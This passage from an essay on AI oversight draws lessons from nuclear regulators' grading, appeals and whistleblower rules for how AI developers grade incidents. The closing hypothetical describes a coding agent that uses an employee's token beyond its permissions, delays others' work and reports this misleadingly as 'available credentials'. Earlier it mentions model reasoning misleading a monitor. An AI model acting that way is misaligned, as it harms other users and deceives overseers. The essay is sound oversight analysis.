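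According to the NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026), the four managers represent the office that did the inspection, the oversight programme, the relevant technical division and the enforcement office. They don't have to be unanimous, but each must at least generally accept the result. If they can't agree, each writes a one-page statement and they meet again, typically within two weeks. If they still can't agree, more senior managers decide.

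According to NRC (2024), an operator that has responded to the preliminary colour can appeal against the final one within 30 days, but only on narrow grounds. Preferring different assumptions in the risk estimate isn't a valid ground if the NRC justified its own. At least one member of the appeal panel must have had no earlier part in the decision. The panel can recommend a more serious colour as well as a less serious one.

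### Disputes over the colours

The agency's staff still exercise a lot of judgement, especially at the bottom of the scale. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) found that the NRC's four regions differed in how many lower-level findings they made. The region with the fewest reactors and inspection hours had the most of these findings. The regions differed less on serious findings. In an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, Paul Blanch, an engineer and former industry whistleblower, called the process "totally arbitrary", which seems too harsh for the upper grades.

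The NRC responded by having staff from headquarters and all four regions grade the same problems. Its analysis confirmed that the regions applied some of the guidance differently. Starting in 2015, the NRC trained inspectors to apply the threshold for minor problems more consistently, and the regions' figures moved closer together.

They also fell, and King's paper shows that green findings made by NRC inspectors dropped much more sharply between 2015 and 2020 than those that came to light because equipment or operations were affected. The pandemic explains part of the low in 2020, and plants did improve. But the difference suggests that inspectors had also become more willing to call a problem minor, and graders can become more consistent by all becoming more lenient.

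The Inspector General's audit found that the screening questions were unclear and left a lot to inspectors' judgement. The NRC had reported that an independent auditor had verified every finding above green for 2015, but the Inspector General found that the agency could not produce any record of those audits. Some of the staff involved didn't know whether anyone had done the audits.

In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved new screening criteria meant to be more objective. At least one member of staff formally objected to the proposal, but the NRC has not published the objection. Under the new rules, an inspector who thinks a problem deserves a higher or lower grade than the criteria give it needs a review board and a director's approval. This should reduce arbitrary decisions, but it also makes it harder to act on a suspicion that doesn't fit the screening questions.

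An outside grader also needs the right information. The NRC's 2001 risk estimate for Davis-Besse, which left out corrosion, would have been yellow on this scale, but the problem turned out to be red.

Outside graders can also come under pressure from politicians or the companies they grade. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to phase out NRC-led mock attacks on nuclear plants by 2028, as Nuclear News reported in *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Operators will then lead the exercises while the NRC observes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) links the change to growing interference by the Trump administration. In September a letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), questioned whether the agency had properly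 assessed the combined effect of its reforms on safety and independent oversight. The NRC argues that a safer industry needs less inspection. Political interference and improved safety could both be part of the explanation, but a grader that was losing its independence would probably make the same argument.

### Outside graders at AI companies

Misaligned acts have no equivalent of core damage, so an outside grader would have to rely more on words than the NRC does. Sidhu and colleagues note that competent people may classify the same incident differently. A developer could measure this disagreement by copying the NRC's exercise and giving the same transcripts to several graders, inside and outside the company, without telling them the original grade.

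Disagreements that mostly run in one direction would suggest that the developer's grades are skewed. Suppose an outsider regrades 200 acts that the developer called "moderate". If the outsider raises 10 of them and lowers 9, the two sides probably differ only on hard cases. If the outsider raises 18 and lowers 1, the developer's grades are probably too low.

METR already has access to transcripts and staff at Anthropic. A METR review published in October 2026 found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and the company has widened its coverage. But these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in November that would put evaluators inside frontier labs (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A legal right of access would be an improvement, because a company couldn't withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

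Outside evaluation wouldn't be enough on its own. If evaluators can only comment on a grade, the developer still decides it, and evaluators who hope for more work from that developer have a reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues dealt with the second problem in Gujarat by assigning auditors to factories at random, paying them from a central fund and having other people repeat some of their measurements. A public body could do the same for AI evaluators, although few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for the AI companies.

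### Raw records and changed grades

Outside graders can only regrade what somebody has kept. GE's files exposed TEPCO, but the contractor's reports at Hamaoka were less complete.

The grading process needs records too. The NRC lists every revision of its grading manual since 2000, with the date and the reason, so an outsider can tell whether a finding became less serious or the rules changed. The agency is less open about individual findings. If the panel lowers a proposed white finding to green before the inspection report comes out, the report lists it as green, and the agency records the panel's conclusion in an internal tracking system.

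For an AI developer, a complete file would include the whole transcript, the model's permissions at the time, the version of the grading rules, and every grade with its author, date and reasons. A grader may need to read the transcript both with and without the model's reasoning, because that reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused.

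Storing transcripts for a long time raises privacy problems because they may contain users' data. More awkwardly, staff may stop writing things down if a court or regulator can use the record against them. TEPCO's maintenance staff left cracks out of their records for much the same reason. After seeing California's subpoenas to OpenAI, an AI company's lawyers might advise reviewers to discuss difficult incidents by phone.

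Automatic logs solve part of this problem, because the reviewer can't choose whether the transcript exists. The reasons for a grade are harder to protect. Lawmakers could punish a missing explanation more heavily than a mistaken one, or limit the use of grading notes in lawsuits unless somebody concealed something. The second option would probably produce franker notes, but people harmed by a model could lose evidence they need.

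### Informants

Both Japanese scandals came to light because someone told the regulator. But officials passed the TEPCO informant's name to the company, and Chubu's senior management dismissed internal warnings. Informants need protection from retaliation and a way to report to someone other than their own managers.

In the United States, federal law forbids nuclear operators and their contractors to punish employees who raise safety concerns. The NRC's own staff can file a "differing professional opinion" and have a panel examine it. One employee did so after an illegal shipment of radioactive waste from the Columbia plant in Washington State, a violation the agency had graded white, objecting to the way the NRC had checked the operator's response. In NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel upheld at least part of the objection and wrote that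 it "could not understand the rationale" for accepting one of the operator's reviews. A developer could offer its reviewers a similar way to contest a grade without leaving the company or going to the press.

California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules for frontier developers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act.

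SB 53's special protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Kei Sugaoka, who exposed TEPCO, had worked for a contractor, so a law written this way would not have covered him. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but grading a moderate act as "low" may not break any law.

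Even with perfect protection, informants are better at exposing forged records than at exposing grades that are too low. Someone who saw a colleague change a measurement knows the change was wrong, but a reviewer who thinks an act should have been graded "moderate" has only an opinion, and may reasonably hesitate to risk a career over it. Companies can also fairly complain that some tips will be mistaken or malicious, and that investigating them takes time.

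### Complete and accurate information

The NRC's rule on complete and accurate information, 10 CFR 50.9, applies to operators and licence applicants. A companion rule, 10 CFR 50.5, lets the agency act against individuals, including contractors' employees, who deliberately submit information they know is incomplete or inaccurate. People who lie to the NRC can also face criminal charges under the general federal law on false statements, as the Davis-Besse engineers did.

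The penalties for those engineers were modest. Andrew Siemaszko received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine, $1,500 for each of three counts, according to the NRC. The convictions came six to seven years after the misleading letters, a long delay for a penalty meant to deter others. Still, a conviction can end a career, and an engineer may fear that more than the company fears a fine.

AI developers already have a version of the duty, because California and New York forbid them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Those laws fine the company, but a stricter rule could require a named manager to sign each incident report and confirm that it includes all the important evidence.

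The duty should apply to the evidence more than to the grade. It is hard to prove that a manager who wrote "low" was lying, but much easier to check a statement that reviewers read the whole transcript, or that staff ran a test ten times and the report describes the worst run. If the reviewers read only a summary, the manager would have to say so.

Personal liability could also make people less honest. A manager who may face charges based on what they knew has a reason to ask fewer questions, and junior staff may worry about signing anything. A court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but in the Davis-Besse prosecution this took a long and close case. It would be safer to reserve personal penalties for deliberate deception and to protect anyone who promptly corrects an honest mistake.

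### One "low" grade under all six safeguards

Suppose a developer's coding agent has to produce a nightly report, and its job is stuck in a queue. The agent finds an employee's access token in a shared folder and uses it to move the job to the front, delaying other people's work by three hours. It writes in its closing summary that it used "available credentials".

A monitor flags the session. The reviewer on duty reads only the summary, assumes the team shared the token, and grades the act "low". But the agent had written in its reasoning that the token belonged to somebody else and that nobody was likely to check. An engineer with nothing at stake who read the full transcript would have graded it "moderate".

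The company's recording rule could catch the mistake first. Staff must log every use of credentials that nobody gave the agent, and the monthly count includes three such acts by the same model, all graded "low". That prompts a second review, in which the reviewer opens the transcript and changes the grade to "moderate".

That grade would require two days of reruns and a temporary block on shared folders. Most managers would accept the new grade because the obligation is small. Suppose this manager has a release the following week and changes the grade back to "low".

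An outside evaluator regrades a random 20% of the acts marked "low", without seeing the company's grade. The sample has a 20% chance of including this act and a 49% chance of including at least one of the three. If it does, the evaluator can read in the raw record what the agent wrote about the token. The log of changed grades also shows that a manager overruled a reviewer a week before a release, which would be a good reason to examine the other two acts.

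If the sample misses all three, the second reviewer can take the dispute to the evaluator without the manager's permission. Finally, someone has to sign the company's quarterly summary for the state, assuming the law requires it to include acts like these. The description "available credentials" is incomplete because it leaves out whose credentials they were. With two conflicting grades on file, the signer would find it hard to claim later that nobody had raised a doubt.

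These safeguards work only if the monitor flags the session or one of the delayed employees complains. Otherwise, there is no entry to count, regrade or dispute. The outside evaluator should therefore also read a random sample of sessions that nobody flagged, even though most of them will be uneventful.
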